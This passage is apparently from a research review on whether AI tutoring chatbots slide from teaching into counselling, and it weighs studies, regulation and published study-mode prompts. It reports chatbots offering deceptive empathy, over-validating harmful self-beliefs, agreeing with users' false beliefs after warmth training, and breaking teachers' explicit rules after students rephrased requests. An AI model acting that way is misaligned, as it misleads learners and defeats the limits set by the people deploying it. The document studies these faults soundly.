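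### When sympathy turns into counselling

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, by Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, contains some of the most detailed criticism of chatbots as counsellors. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors wrote prompts telling various language models to follow cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. They tested the prompts in 110 sessions with themselves as the clients, and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. Three licensed psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a chatbot replied to clients' messages from published counselling conversations. The team derived 15 ethical risks from this material.

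None of these sessions was a lesson, and the paper doesn't say how often each problem occurred. The models are old, the most recent being from the Llama 3.2 and Claude 3 families. But people who knew about counselling had instructed these chatbots, so there is little reason to expect better from a tutor that starts counselling by accident, with a learner who never asked for it.

One risk is what a psychologist in the study called deceptive empathy. Chatbots said things like "I understand" and "I hear you", which the clinicians considered misleading because nobody is there to understand or hear. A tutor can avoid the philosophical question of whether a machine could ever understand someone. It can say "This step is frustrating", which acknowledges the learner's difficulty without claiming anything about the chatbot's inner life.

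The clinicians didn't want chatbots to be cold, however. In one simulated session, a client wrote about being lonely and depressed, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't help and that the client should talk to a professional or someone they trusted. A psychologist condemned this as abandonment and wanted the chatbot to provide a crisis line "with empathy and compassion". This is hard to reconcile with the view that any display of empathy by a chatbot is deceptive. The clinicians were probably objecting both to chatbots that pretended to be companions and to chatbots that turned people away. A rule that a tutor must never respond to feelings would prevent false companionship, but it could also lead the tutor to turn students away.

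Over-validation, another risk, can also occur in teaching. A client in one of the simulated sessions believed that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot called this a heavy burden, and the psychologists thought it had reinforced a belief that a therapist would have helped her question. Suppose a student writes, "I've tried this three times, I'm just stupid." A chatbot might say how painful it must be to feel stupid and ask how long the student has felt this way. This counselling reply doesn't challenge the student's judgement of themselves. A tutor can instead say that the step is frustrating, point out that the first two lines of the working are correct, and ask the student to try the third again. This reply is kinder and closer to the lesson because it uses the student's own work as evidence that they aren't stupid.

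Reasonable people would disagree about how much sympathy a tutor should offer before getting on with the lesson. Some students find even one sentence of sympathy patronising, while others can't concentrate until someone has acknowledged that they are upset. If the student keeps returning to the feeling, or says something that suggests danger, the lesson should wait.

Luettgau and colleagues reviewed the messages that their safety filter had flagged and found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09 percent of everything the chatbot wrote. But they were looking for harmful advice, and a reply without such advice can still falsely claim to understand someone or take over a mathematics lesson.

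### What the law adds

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires online services aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. The rule that implements the act also prohibits a service from making a child disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. This limit is close to the criterion of use, and a tutor that wouldn't continue until a ten-year-old had described their feelings would be hard to defend.

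The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in education and at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The ban could therefore apply to a voice tutor that infers anxiety from a student's tone of voice, but it doesn't apply to a tutor that judges a student's mood only from the meaning of the words.

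Some American states have begun to regulate AI therapy. Iftikhar and colleagues point to Illinois's HB1806, which bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating therapeutically with patients, and requires licensed professionals to oversee any treatment recommendations AI produces. A kind word to a student working on fractions is not therapy, but a tutor that tried to treat the student's anxiety would come much closer, and selling the product as a mathematics tutor might not protect the company.

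## Do today's tutoring chatbots still do this?

Koyuturk and colleagues tested a ChatGPT release from March 2023. Students now use chatbots built on much newer models, which may not behave the same way. Recent chatbots still often fail to follow a teacher's instructions, and the big AI companies have deliberately built some questions about the learner into their tutors, but no study described here has counted how often a tutor now asks an unsolicited personal question or starts counselling.

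### Nine hundred conversations

The most relevant recent evidence is *EduWild*, a dataset that Carnegie Mellon University researchers described in October 2026. It contains 1,726 conversations with 217 chatbots, held between February 2025 and July 2026. Higher-education teachers built the chatbots during a nine-week online course by writing instructions in ordinary language on Playlab, a nonprofit platform. The dataset includes those instructions, so readers can compare what each chatbot did with what its teacher wanted.

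In nearly half of the conversations, teachers were trying out their own or a colleague's chatbot. The researchers looked for failures only in the other 900, which came from the intended users of 35 chatbots, most of which were for students. All the users were adults.

Most of the chatbots were using fairly recent models when the researchers exported the data. Of the 217 chatbots, 158 ran on Claude models, nearly always Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 ran on GPT models, nearly always GPT-5.4. Among the 35 with outside users, 30 ran on Claude and five on GPT. The researchers did not record the model at the time of each conversation. The earliest conversations, from February 2025, must have used older models, because neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 existed then.

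Only eight of the 35 chatbots were mainly for helping people learn, while 13 provided information and 14 helped with tasks. Five chatbots accounted for 56 percent of the 900 conversations. Four of the ten most popular chatbots answer questions about things like the syllabus, due dates and grades, which give them little reason to ask about a student's feelings. Another of the ten coaches adult English learners in writing a goal for their studies, career, time management or savings. It would be hard to do this without asking about the learner's life, so a simple count of personal questions would include many that the teacher wanted.

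The EduWild conversations were also short. At least half contained no more than three user messages, and 28 percent ended after a single exchange. In the 2023 therapist transcript, the replies most like counselling were the sixth and seventh. Many of the EduWild conversations ended too early for a similar shift to appear.

### What the failure rates mean

The researchers defined 29 kinds of failure, which they call codes, and sorted them into four groups. Seven are factual, such as giving wrong information or ignoring a rubric the teacher supplied. Nine concern the workflow, or course of the conversation, and include unanswered questions and skipped steps. Six are diagnostic, such as missing a learner's mistake or misjudging their level. Seven are pedagogical, such as giving away the answer or offering vague feedback. One conversation can have several codes. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled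 most of the conversations.

Six codes have some bearing on whether a chatbot keeps to its role. The researchers highlighted every code that appeared in more than 10 percent of conversations, and they did not highlight the last two in this table.

| Failure | Share of conversations | What counts | Would it include a personal question or counselling reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped or missing structure | 53.8% | The chatbot omits a step that the teacher's instructions require | Only if the chatbot omitted a required step as well |
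| No expectation setup | 33.4% | The chatbot doesn't tell the learner at the start what it can do or what to expect | No |
| Multi-question overload | 21.1% | The chatbot asks several questions at once and the learner answers at most one | Yes, but only because of the number of questions |
| Guardrail breach | 16.6% | The chatbot does something the instructions explicitly forbid | Only if the teacher had forbidden it |
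| Off-task drift | 10% or less | The chatbot follows the learner away from its purpose and doesn't return | Only if the learner changed the subject |
| Ignored learner signal | 10% or less | The learner expresses confusion, frustration or lack of time, and the chatbot carries on unchanged | No, except where the reply ignores such a signal |

The first figure is not a rate of role drift, because it can include chatbots that stayed in the role of tutor throughout. For example, a chatbot gets this code if the teacher asked for an opening check-in and a closing summary and it provided neither. If the missing step was a question about the learner, the chatbot was less personal than its teacher intended.

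A missing introduction is also weak evidence about whether a chatbot is acting as a tutor. A tutor that opens with a good question about fractions gets the code if it doesn't first explain what it can help with, but a chatbot that introduced itself as a mathematics tutor and then asked about the learner's childhood would not.

Breaches of explicit prohibitions are more informative. They can occur only where a teacher has prohibited something, so the rate among those chatbots must be at least 16.6 percent. This suggests that putting a rule against personal questions in the instructions doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will obey it. But the researchers' example is a chatbot that writes a student's essay after the student rephrases the request twice. Few students will press a tutor like this to ask how they feel, so the breach rate for a rule against personal questions could be much lower.

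Suppose a chatbot is teaching fractions and the teacher's instructions don't mention feelings. It asks whether mathematics makes the learner anxious, the learner says "a bit", and the chatbot spends its next four messages on anxiety. This isn't off-task drift under the researchers' definition, because the learner didn't change the subject. In their example of drift, a chemistry tutor spends four turns recommending video games after the student brings up something else. The fractions chatbot also hasn't done anything it was told not to do or ignored a signal from the learner.

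A judge might still record this behaviour under either of two codes. One diagnostic code covers chatbots that misread what a student is asking for, and a pedagogical code covers tutors that use an unsuitable teaching approach, or none where the task needs one. But the same codes also cover a chatbot that starts a Socratic dialogue when a student asks about the syllabus, so their totals would not show how many cases involved counselling.

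The codes also count too little sympathy as a failure, but not too much. One covers a chatbot that repeats an explanation word for word to a student who still doesn't understand, but none of the 29 covers a chatbot that dwells on the student's frustration. This is reasonable in a general study of teaching, since ignoring a stuck student is a familiar fault, but it means that a low total of failures would be poor evidence that a chatbot avoids counselling.

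Someone could look for the behaviour in the same conversations, because the researchers plan to share the dataset with others who agree not to identify anyone in it. They replaced personal information with placeholders, which will hide some of what learners disclosed but should leave most of the chatbots' questions readable.

### Do chatbots ask too many questions?

The overload figure doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots are generally too inquisitive, because some older models asked questions less often than human tutors in an experiment. In *Comparing Behavioral Patterns of LLM and Human Tutors*, Kucheria, Sawhney and Hellas (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B reply to students learning Italian prepositions, and compared their replies with those of human tutors. They classified the tutors' actions as questions, hints, corrections, confirmations or anything else. Questions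 made up 21.5 percent of the human tutors' actions but only about 7 percent of GPT-4o's and Gemini's. Llama's mix of actions was closer to the human one.

These chatbots chose from a list of actions, had no instruction to be interactive, and were replying to students who had a particular phrase to translate. Under these conditions, two of the three asked questions less often than people did, which suggests that how often a chatbot asks questions depends heavily on the set-up and the model.

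The models tended to put more into each reply than human tutors did. Human tutors performed a single action in about 72 percent of their replies, compared with 43 percent for Gemini and 32 percent for GPT-4o, while 82 percent of Llama's replies combined two actions. A tutor that follows a correction with a question has more chances to ask an unnecessary one. But the experiment did not count personal questions or counselling separately, and the models only wrote the next reply in an existing conversation, so they had no chance to drift over several turns.

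Neither Kucheria and colleagues nor the EduWild researchers tested current models for unprompted personal questions or emotional replies in lessons. Other tests from 2026 may exist, but these two studies can't show whether the behaviour has become rarer or persists.

### What the study modes ask

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each offer a mode in which the chatbot guides learners with questions instead of just giving answers. The companies' pages describe how they want these modes to behave. Those descriptions help in deciding whether a question is unsolicited, but they don't show how often the chatbot behaves differently.

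When OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025, it said the chatbot would adjust lessons using its memory of previous chats and questions about skill level. It also promised "self-reflection prompts". In teaching, self-reflection usually means thinking about one's own learning, such as why a method failed, but the phrase could also cover more personal questions. *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a later OpenAI help page, gives only examples about the work. The chatbot may ask what learners already know, where they got stuck or what step they would try next. The page also recommends that learners put their level, goal and any deadline in their first message, which leaves the chatbot little need to ask intake questions.

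The apparent system prompt that Willison extracted includes intake questions, but it also includes an instruction to keep the session moving and "always know the next step". A tutor that followed this instruction would not spend five messages on a learner's loneliness. However, the prompt dates from launch day, and OpenAI may have changed it since. Study mode now works with every ChatGPT model, so even a thorough test of one model wouldn't show how the others behave in it.

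Memory could make a lesson personal without the tutor asking anything. If the learner's settings allow it, study mode can draw on saved memories or past chats. OpenAI gives harmless examples, such as learning goals and topics already studied, but people also use ChatGPT for other things. Hypothetically, a student who discussed a breakup with it on Monday might not want the breakup to come up in a statistics lesson on Tuesday. Counting the tutor's questions would not detect such cases.

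Google's Guided Learning, which arrived in Gemini a week after study mode, has a more sociable design. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) promises probing, open-ended questions and a "judgment-free space" where people can ask anything. *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* (Meares, 2025) says Google made the chatbot a friendly "study buddy" that uses natural language and emoji to build rapport, because students said this kind of partner would engage them. Google's articles describe questions about the subject and don't mention questions about learners' private lives. But people often build rapport by asking personal questions, so a chatbot instructed to build rapport has some reason to ask them.

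*Gemini Guided Learning System Prompt*, a text on a personal website, would limit this behavior considerably if it is genuine. The page is undated and includes no confirmation from Google. The text describes a warm and encouraging peer tutor but forbids social greetings and generic praise. The tutor should work out the learner's level from the first message, and ask about it only if it is unclear and would significantly change the lesson. For broad topics, the tutor may also ask about prior knowledge, interests and available time. These questions are clearly useful, since a learner with ten minutes needs a different lesson from one with a free afternoon.

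Under the supposed prompt, the tutor should also give a very frustrated learner whatever they need to get unstuck, whether a hint, the next step or the answer to that part. This deals with the cause of the frustration and leaves little room for counselling. If the learner wanders off the subject, the tutor should first try to lead them back, and should check with them before making a larger change. Like the EduWild definition of drift, this rule covers only cases where the learner is the one who wanders.

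The emphasis on substance over friendliness is hard to reconcile with Meares's account of a chatbot that builds rapport through emoji. Under the instructions in the text, the tutor should use emoji to illustrate key terms and avoid using them as emotional reactions. Google may have revised its instructions, or the text may be inaccurate.

Anthropic's learning mode seems the least likely to ask learners about themselves. The example questions in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025), "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?", are both about the work. Anthropic first offered the mode to universities and, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features*, later made it available to all users.

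Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) reproduces the instructions that Claude supplies for a calculus course. They contain no intake questions about the learner. The chatbot should adapt to the student's "apparent knowledge level", which it can judge from what the student writes, and should ask for clarification if it can't tell whether the student wants tutoring or a finished study aid. When making flashcards or a study guide, it should avoid a string of preliminary questions unless it lacks essential information. For a struggling student, the instructions recommend smaller steps, analogies and a different approach. The analogies should suit the student's field of study, so the chatbot might ask what that field is, which would be a very mild personal question.

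A researcher who counted every question about a learner's school level or goal as a fault would therefore be counting questions that some of these products are designed to ask. None of the company pages or prompts described here calls for questions about family, health or past distress. The supposed Gemini prompt and Northeastern's copy of the Claude instructions don't forbid such questions either. If either tutor asked one for no reason related to the lesson, the question would be unsolicited but wouldn't break an explicit rule.

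### School-age learners

Stray personal questions matter most for children and teenagers, the learners about whom there is the least evidence. EduWild includes only adults. Of the chatbot studies described so far, only the 2023 workshop in Palermo observed school students, and it was not designed to look for this behaviour. OpenAI said at launch that it had built study mode with college students in mind.

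Teenagers are now likely to use ChatGPT's study mode, even though it isn't the default in their version of the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, from August 2026, says the company automatically places users in a teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* reports that the chatbot will try to redirect teenagers to study mode when they seem to be avoiding their homework, and that they or their parents can schedule hours when study mode comes on automatically.

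Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that randomised trials of study mode had found gains in performance, but declined to give figures. Those figures wouldn't show whether the tutor had asked anything inappropriate, because a student can do well on a test even after being asked an intrusive question in the lesson.

The teenage version has new limits on how the chatbot presents itself. Jonas said it shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings or is sentient. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said in Republic World's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Teens, Promising a More Age-Appropriate Chatbot* that the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the chatbot.

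These limits address part of the problem with counselling replies, since a tutor that follows them can't tell a student that it feels sad for them. But the restrictions Jonas described cover what the chatbot says about itself. A chatbot could still ask ChatGPT's 2023 question about managing emotions, because it could do so without claiming to be a friend, have feelings or be sentient.

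## Why does a request for interaction bring out personal questions?

In the therapist transcript, ChatGPT asked about the user's bad experiences in its first reply, when the user had said only that they wanted to learn interactively about the negative aspects of social media. The user hadn't yet confided anything, so although confiding may keep a counselling tone going, it can't have started this one. The cause must be the request, the subject, the model's training or some mixture of them.

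No study described here has isolated the cause, but the 2023 transcripts allow some comparisons because the testers worded their requests in several ways while staying on roughly the same subject.

### What "interactive" leaves open

A teacher who asks a chatbot to be interactive has decided that it should ask questions, but not what it should ask about. Koyuturk and colleagues tried the following wordings, among others.

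| Wording of the request | What ChatGPT asked in its first reply |
|---|---|
| "include me in the conversation by asking questions" | Why the user was interested, and whether they or others had suffered |
| "make it interactive by asking questions" | Seven questions used as headings, such as whether the user had noticed effects on mental health |
| "ask one question at a time", "like a teacher" | Whether the user had ever felt compelled to use social media, and how this affected their life |
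| "an educative conversation" | Nothing |
| "ask me one short question to assess my learning" | What algorithms mainly use to choose posts (and whether the picture showed the user's cat) |

The request for an educative conversation is a useful baseline because ChatGPT answered it with a lecture. A chatbot that asks nothing can't ask anything personal. The probability of a personal question therefore has two parts:

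P(personal question) = P(question) × P(personal, given a question)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot asks a question in 10 percent of its first replies about the harms of social media, and 40 percent of those questions are personal. Learners would then get a personal question in 4 percent of first replies. If a request to be interactive made the chatbot ask a question every time, they would get a personal question in 40 percent of first replies, even though the share of questions that are personal had not changed.

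Telling the chatbot what its questions are for could reduce the other part. In the long lesson that followed the last wording in the table, ChatGPT asked 13 questions about the material. Five were about body image, but none asked how the learner felt about their own body. When the learner answered that social media "lower our self confidence", ChatGPT praised the answer, added to it and moved on to the culture of comparison.

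This comparison is imperfect because the prompt for that lesson also listed the topics and described each step. A shorter prompt is a closer match. It asked ChatGPT to teach the bad sides of social media use and to ask questions that assessed the user's understanding. The paper lists it under limited coverage rather than personal questions, because the interaction stopped unless the tester kept asking things. But the appendix includes only a comment on this prompt, not the conversation itself.

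The word "interactive" doesn't always lead to questions about feelings, either. One successful prompt required a "completely interactive" conversation, but it also named two topics and set five rules. When a tester played a psychology student, ChatGPT began with the intake questions specified in the prompt, then asked how echo chambers affect people's view of the world.

### What teachers write in their instructions

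Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much teachers specify in a chatbot's instructions. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 27 middle-school teachers at workshops in two American states. The teachers had about an hour to explore the software and build and test a chatbot. They wrote most of their instructions in two free-text boxes, Purpose and Rules, and the researchers sorted the contents by theme.

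Pedagogical strategy, or how the chatbot should guide or question students, appeared in 16 teachers' Purpose boxes and 24 teachers' Rules boxes. Persona or tone appeared in only five Purpose boxes and two Rules boxes. For example, one teacher told the chatbot to act as the Pharaoh of Ancient Egypt.

Most of the teachers did have a view on tone, since 24 of the 27 used the software's separate settings for character and tone. Eighteen chose "encouraging" and ten chose "patient", the two most common choices. Some may have left tone out of the boxes because they had already chosen it in these settings. The testers who typed requests into ChatGPT in 2023 had no such settings to remind them that they could choose a tone.

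In *Bespoke Bots*, Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked ten university instructors in science, technology and mathematics to rank ten kinds of customisation. Each instructor could give high priority to at most three. Six gave it to pedagogical strategy but only one to persona and tone, which two rated medium priority, six low and one unimportant. These are stated preferences, so they don't show what the instructors would write in a prompt.

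A low ranking for persona can reflect a strong opinion about it. The instructor who called persona unimportant thought a chatbot should have none. He wanted a neutral or academic tone because he feared that students would form relationships with an AI and stop interacting with other people.

Hou and colleagues also analysed 182 prompts and feature descriptions from public collections for educators, where persona and tone was the fourth most common category. Teachers who copy a ready-made prompt may therefore get one that defines the chatbot's role, while those who write their own may not think to define it.

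Neither study counted how many teachers said what the chatbot's questions should be about, which is the figure that matters most here. A persona doesn't specify what the chatbot should ask about. "Like a teacher" didn't prevent personal questions in 2023, and "encouraging" gives even less guidance. One of the middle-school teachers came much closer to specifying this by describing a fractions tutor that would give hints, correct misconceptions and use visuals. That description covers the interaction itself and leaves little room for questions about the student's mood.

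Riahi and colleagues then used a judge model to rate how well the chatbots followed their settings when the teachers tried them out. Of the 27 chatbots, 22 passed on persona, 19 on rules and 16 on purpose. The sample is small, and the researchers point out that a broad purpose may be harder to reflect in a single reply than a tone. If the pattern holds, chatbots adopt an encouraging manner more reliably than they follow the aim of the lesson, which would be a problem for a teacher who wanted to avoid counselling replies. The ratings don't show whether any chatbot asked a personal question.

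### A subject close to mental health

The subject may matter as much as the wording of the request. When a tester asked ChatGPT to talk as a friend about the negative aspects of social media, three of its seven points dealt with feelings such as anxiety, inadequacy and self-doubt. The tester had not asked for questions, so the focus on feelings most likely came from the subject.

When a chatbot has to turn such points into questions for the user, some of the questions will be about the user's feelings. The reply with seven numbered questions looks very much like an example of this. Under the question about mental health, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on inadequacy and low self-esteem that could have appeared unchanged in the lecture.

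One plausible reason is the training text. People who write about social media and mood often address the reader directly, in self-help articles, questionnaires and forum replies. Questions about fractions mostly come from exercises. A model trained on both would give "Have you ever felt this way?" a much higher probability after a passage on envy than after a passage on denominators. This is a guess about the data, which the 2023 team didn't examine.

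The subject alone can't explain the personal questions. The tester who played a psychology student named mental health as one of the risks of social media, which gave ChatGPT an easy opening for a personal question. ChatGPT instead explained how comparison can leave people feeling inadequate, then asked in general terms what strategies "individuals can develop" to protect themselves.

Still, the subject affected the advice. In the lesson with 13 questions, ChatGPT asked how people could keep a positive view of their bodies, and the learner didn't know. ChatGPT then recommended self-care and positive affirmations, and added that everyone is unique and valuable whatever they look like. This answered its question, but similar advice would be out of place in a lesson on fractions.

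A comparison would test how much the subject contributes. Researchers could take the request from the therapist transcript, replace "the negative aspects of social media" with "fractions", and submit both versions many times. They would need only the first replies, since the question is how the behaviour starts. If personal questions were about as common with fractions, the wording would be the better explanation. If they nearly disappeared, the subject would have to be part of the cause.

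Fractions are further from mental health than the harms of social media are, and hardly anyone thinks of fractions as harmful, so the two subjects differ in two ways. A request about the negative aspects of pesticides would help separate these differences, because pesticides can do harm but have little to do with self-esteem. So would a request about how social media algorithms work, which would still be about social media but not about its harms. Adding "to assess my learning" to half of the requests on each subject would also show whether a stated purpose prevents personal questions even when the subject is painful.

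The transcripts weakly suggest that a vague request and a painful subject have the most effect when they occur together. But even a careful test on a current chatbot would only show what causes personal questions now, which may differ from what caused them in March 2023.

### What the 2023 authors suspected

Koyuturk and colleagues thought the cause might lie in ChatGPT's training, but they did not test any of their explanations. They suggested that the original training data contained relatively little educational conversation, and they suspected that preference tuning had favoured textbook-like answers. They also thought ChatGPT might lose the teacher's role because nobody had fine-tuned it (trained it further) to teach.

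A shortage of tutoring dialogue in the training data could explain why ChatGPT fell back on other kinds of conversation, but not why it fell back on counselling rather than, say, a job interview or a quiz show. Explaining that also requires assuming that the data contained plenty of counselling-like conversation about social media, so the explanation would again depend on the topic.

Tuning a model towards textbook answers would explain lecturing better than counselling. It fits the bullet points, the essays and the "educative conversation" that contained no question. The paper also suggests that tuning caused ChatGPT's habit of writing the student's answers itself, which is plausible because a model tuned to give complete answers is unlikely to stop and wait. But this tuning should make all questions rarer, including personal ones. At most, it could explain why ChatGPT was poor at conversation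 in general and so responded oddly when asked to pose questions.

The lack of special fine-tuning can't by itself explain the personal questions, because the successful lessons came from the same ChatGPT, also without it. Training on more tutoring data might not reduce these questions. In the recordings of Polygence's human tutors, rapport, personal guidance and coaching took up as much as a quarter of the first session. A model trained to imitate such sessions might ask about the learner more often, though perhaps with better judgement about what to ask.

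### Training for warmth

Preference tuning could also have encouraged personal questions by rewarding warmth. If raters prefer replies that show an interest in them, training will make such replies more likely, and people often show interest by asking about someone's experience. Tuning plausibly does reward such replies, but the evidence on warmth concerns a result other than personal questions.

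Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to be warmer. They rewrote the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations, containing 3,667 pairs of messages, in a warmer style with the same content, then fine-tuned the models on the result. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured how much more likely the models' text was to follow "The friend said" than "The stranger said".

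The team compared the warm models with the originals on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got between 4 and 35 percent of the answers wrong, depending on the task, and warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. When the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions with no personal remarks.

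Two of the models were also trained in a cold, concise style on the same conversations. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so the warmth, rather than the extra training, seems to have caused the errors. Asking those two models for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. This matters for tutors because companies often request warmth that way. An upset learner who believes a half plus a third is two fifths might get agreement instead of a correction. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a standard mathematics test, but its problems didn't include a sad student's wrong answer.

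The experiment found more errors and more agreement, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't report how many questions the models asked, so it doesn't show an increase in personal questions. They also trained the models directly on rewritten replies, so the results can't establish that ordinary preference tuning rewards warmth.

Warmth is a better explanation for some of ChatGPT's later replies in the therapist transcript than for its first. When the user felt lonely, ChatGPT called this a common experience without giving evidence, a comforting but unreliable statement that one might expect from a warm model. But the user had expressed no sadness before the first reply. To test whether warmth affects the number of personal questions, researchers could give the same request for interaction to warm, cold and original versions of one model and count the personal questions in their first replies.

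### Playing a part, or doing as asked

Another possible explanation for the first reply is that the chatbot is playing the wrong character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot continues a conversation as some character in it would. The character depends partly on the conversation's tone and subject, and largely on the people and plots in the training text. They use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot told users in February 2023 that it loved them. Rejected lovers are common in fiction, so a conversation that resembles a love story can lead the chatbot to play one.

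"Role play with large language models" argues that a chatbot doesn't settle on one character in advance. It compares the chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions who never chooses an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

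On this account, a request for questions about the harms of social media would suit a teacher, an interviewer, a worried friend or a counsellor. The model gives each role some probability, and chance determines which one it takes on. In the counsellor's role, it would start by asking about the user's bad experiences.

Shanahan and colleagues offer this as a useful way to describe chatbots and report no experiment. They also discuss only the model before reinforcement learning. ChatGPT had already gone through that training, which tends to make a friendly, helpful assistant much more likely than any other character. ChatGPT may therefore have had a narrower range of roles than the theatrical description implies.

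The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT did what the user asked. The user wanted to be included in the conversation through questions, so it asked them about themselves. An ordinary assistant could do this without acting as a counsellor. The first reply opens like an ordinary assistant's, with "Sure, I'd be happy to", and contains no sympathy or comfort.

Both accounts describe the same calculation of likely next words, but they lead to different predictions. If the request was merely ambiguous, a clear instruction should stop the personal questions regardless of the user's tone. If the tone of a conversation can select a character, a confiding tone should still bring out personal questions even when the instruction is clear.

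Researchers could test this by telling the chatbot every time to ask only questions that check the learner's understanding. Half of the requests would sound like a student preparing for an exam, and half like someone talking to a close friend. The friendly requests should not mention any trouble, because a kind question would then be a normal reply. More personal questions after the friendly requests would support the role-play account, while no difference would favour the simpler account.

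The existing transcripts fit the simpler account of the first reply somewhat better. Given a clear instruction about what to ask, ChatGPT asked five questions about body image without asking about the learner's own. The question about the cat is an exception, because that prompt also specified what the question should be for. Small talk about a pet doesn't assess learning, but it suits the role of joking teacher that the prompt assigned to ChatGPT.

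## Why does a counselling tone persist once it has begun?

The vague request and painful subject may explain why the therapist transcript began with personal questions, but they are a weaker explanation for the advice at the end.

A counselling tone may persist because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, which soon includes its own earlier questions and the learner's answers. A question about feelings followed by a sad answer looks more like the start of a counselling session than part of a lesson, so the chatbot becomes more likely to continue counselling. The learner then responds to that as well, which adds to the pattern.

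Other explanations concern the instructions, which may lose influence as a conversation grows or drop out of the text altogether.

### A calculation with two roles

Some invented numbers show how strong this feedback could be. Suppose that at the start of a lesson the teacher's role has a probability of 80 percent and the counsellor's 20 percent. A reply in the teacher's role asks about feelings with probability 0.1, and one in the counsellor's role with probability 0.7. The chance that the first reply asks about feelings is then

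0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.08 + 0.14 = 0.22

Of that 22 percent, 14 points come from the counsellor's role. Once the question has appeared, the probability of that role is therefore 0.14 / 0.22, or about 64 percent, whereas before the question it was the less likely role.

The learner's answer can shift the shares further. Suppose a confiding answer is three times as likely in a counselling conversation as in a lesson. The table applies the same arithmetic to several openings.

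| The conversation so far | Counsellor's share | Chance that the next reply asks about feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 22% |
| A question about feelings | 64% | 48% |
| A question about feelings and a confiding answer | 84% | 60% |
| A question about feelings, then a reply without one | 37% | 32% |
| A first reply without a question about feelings | 8% | 15% |

The same process also keeps a good lesson on course. In the last row, after three replies without a question about feelings, the counsellor's share is below 1 percent.

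In this calculation, the chatbot's own questions don't make counselling more common overall. In the 22 percent of conversations that begin with a question about feelings, the chance of another rises to 48 percent. In the rest it falls to 15 percent, so the average stays at 22 percent. The first question only separates conversations that will probably continue as counselling from those that probably won't. But learners can raise the average. If everyone who gets such a question confides, and the other learners write nothing that changes the chances, the average for the second reply is about 25 percent. The experiment by Zhan and colleagues gives some reason to expect learners to confide, since most people in it told the data-collecting chatbots something personal.

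This model describes only how a chatbot might reply. The network inside it need not contain anything like a teacher, a counsellor or a pair of percentages.

### Instructions that lose their hold

A teacher's instructions should counteract this feedback, but they may weaken over a long conversation. The early evidence comes from models that are now mostly of historical interest. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, by having them talk to each other for eight rounds. For example, one prompt might require every reply to be in French, and the other might tell its chatbot to be very happy.

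The team tested whether a chatbot was still following its prompt in a given round by replacing the other speaker's message with a question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The team wrote 100 prompts to test this way and averaged the scores from 200 conversations between randomly paired chatbots. LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its prompts, and GPT-3.5 also drifted from its own.

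LLaMA2 also began to follow instructions given only to the other speaker, though it had seen only the messages written under them. If a tutor picks up a learner's manner in the same way, a confiding learner will get a more confiding tutor. In 2023, Koyuturk and colleagues noticed that a prompt for friendly behaviour worked at first, but ChatGPT became more formal as it reflected the way the user wrote. They give no measurements of this.

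Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the step in which a network weights each earlier token before computing the next one. In LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, they tracked the share of the weight on the system prompt. In the part of the network they plotted, this share stayed nearly level within each reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next. As they acknowledge, this shows only that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it decline together.

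They then artificially raised the prompt's share of attention. If that share is π, their method replaces it with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. The chatbot followed its prompt better, which is some evidence that attention plays a part. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and worked better than the attention method in later rounds. Stronger versions of both methods lowered the chatbot's score on a test of general knowledge.

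None of these conversations was a lesson. The prompts covered things a program could check, such as language, answer format and remembered facts, although one of the five categories was the chatbot's character. Fading could explain why a tutor stops teaching, but not why it starts counselling instead of, say, writing essays. The learner's own messages could steer it towards counselling.

### Instructions that drop out of the text

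In the 2023 system, the teacher's opening instructions could disappear completely, because the software shortened any conversation longer than about 1,500 words. With a 150-word prompt and 200-word exchanges, a conversation would pass that limit in the seventh exchange. If the software removed the oldest text first, it would start with the teacher's instructions.

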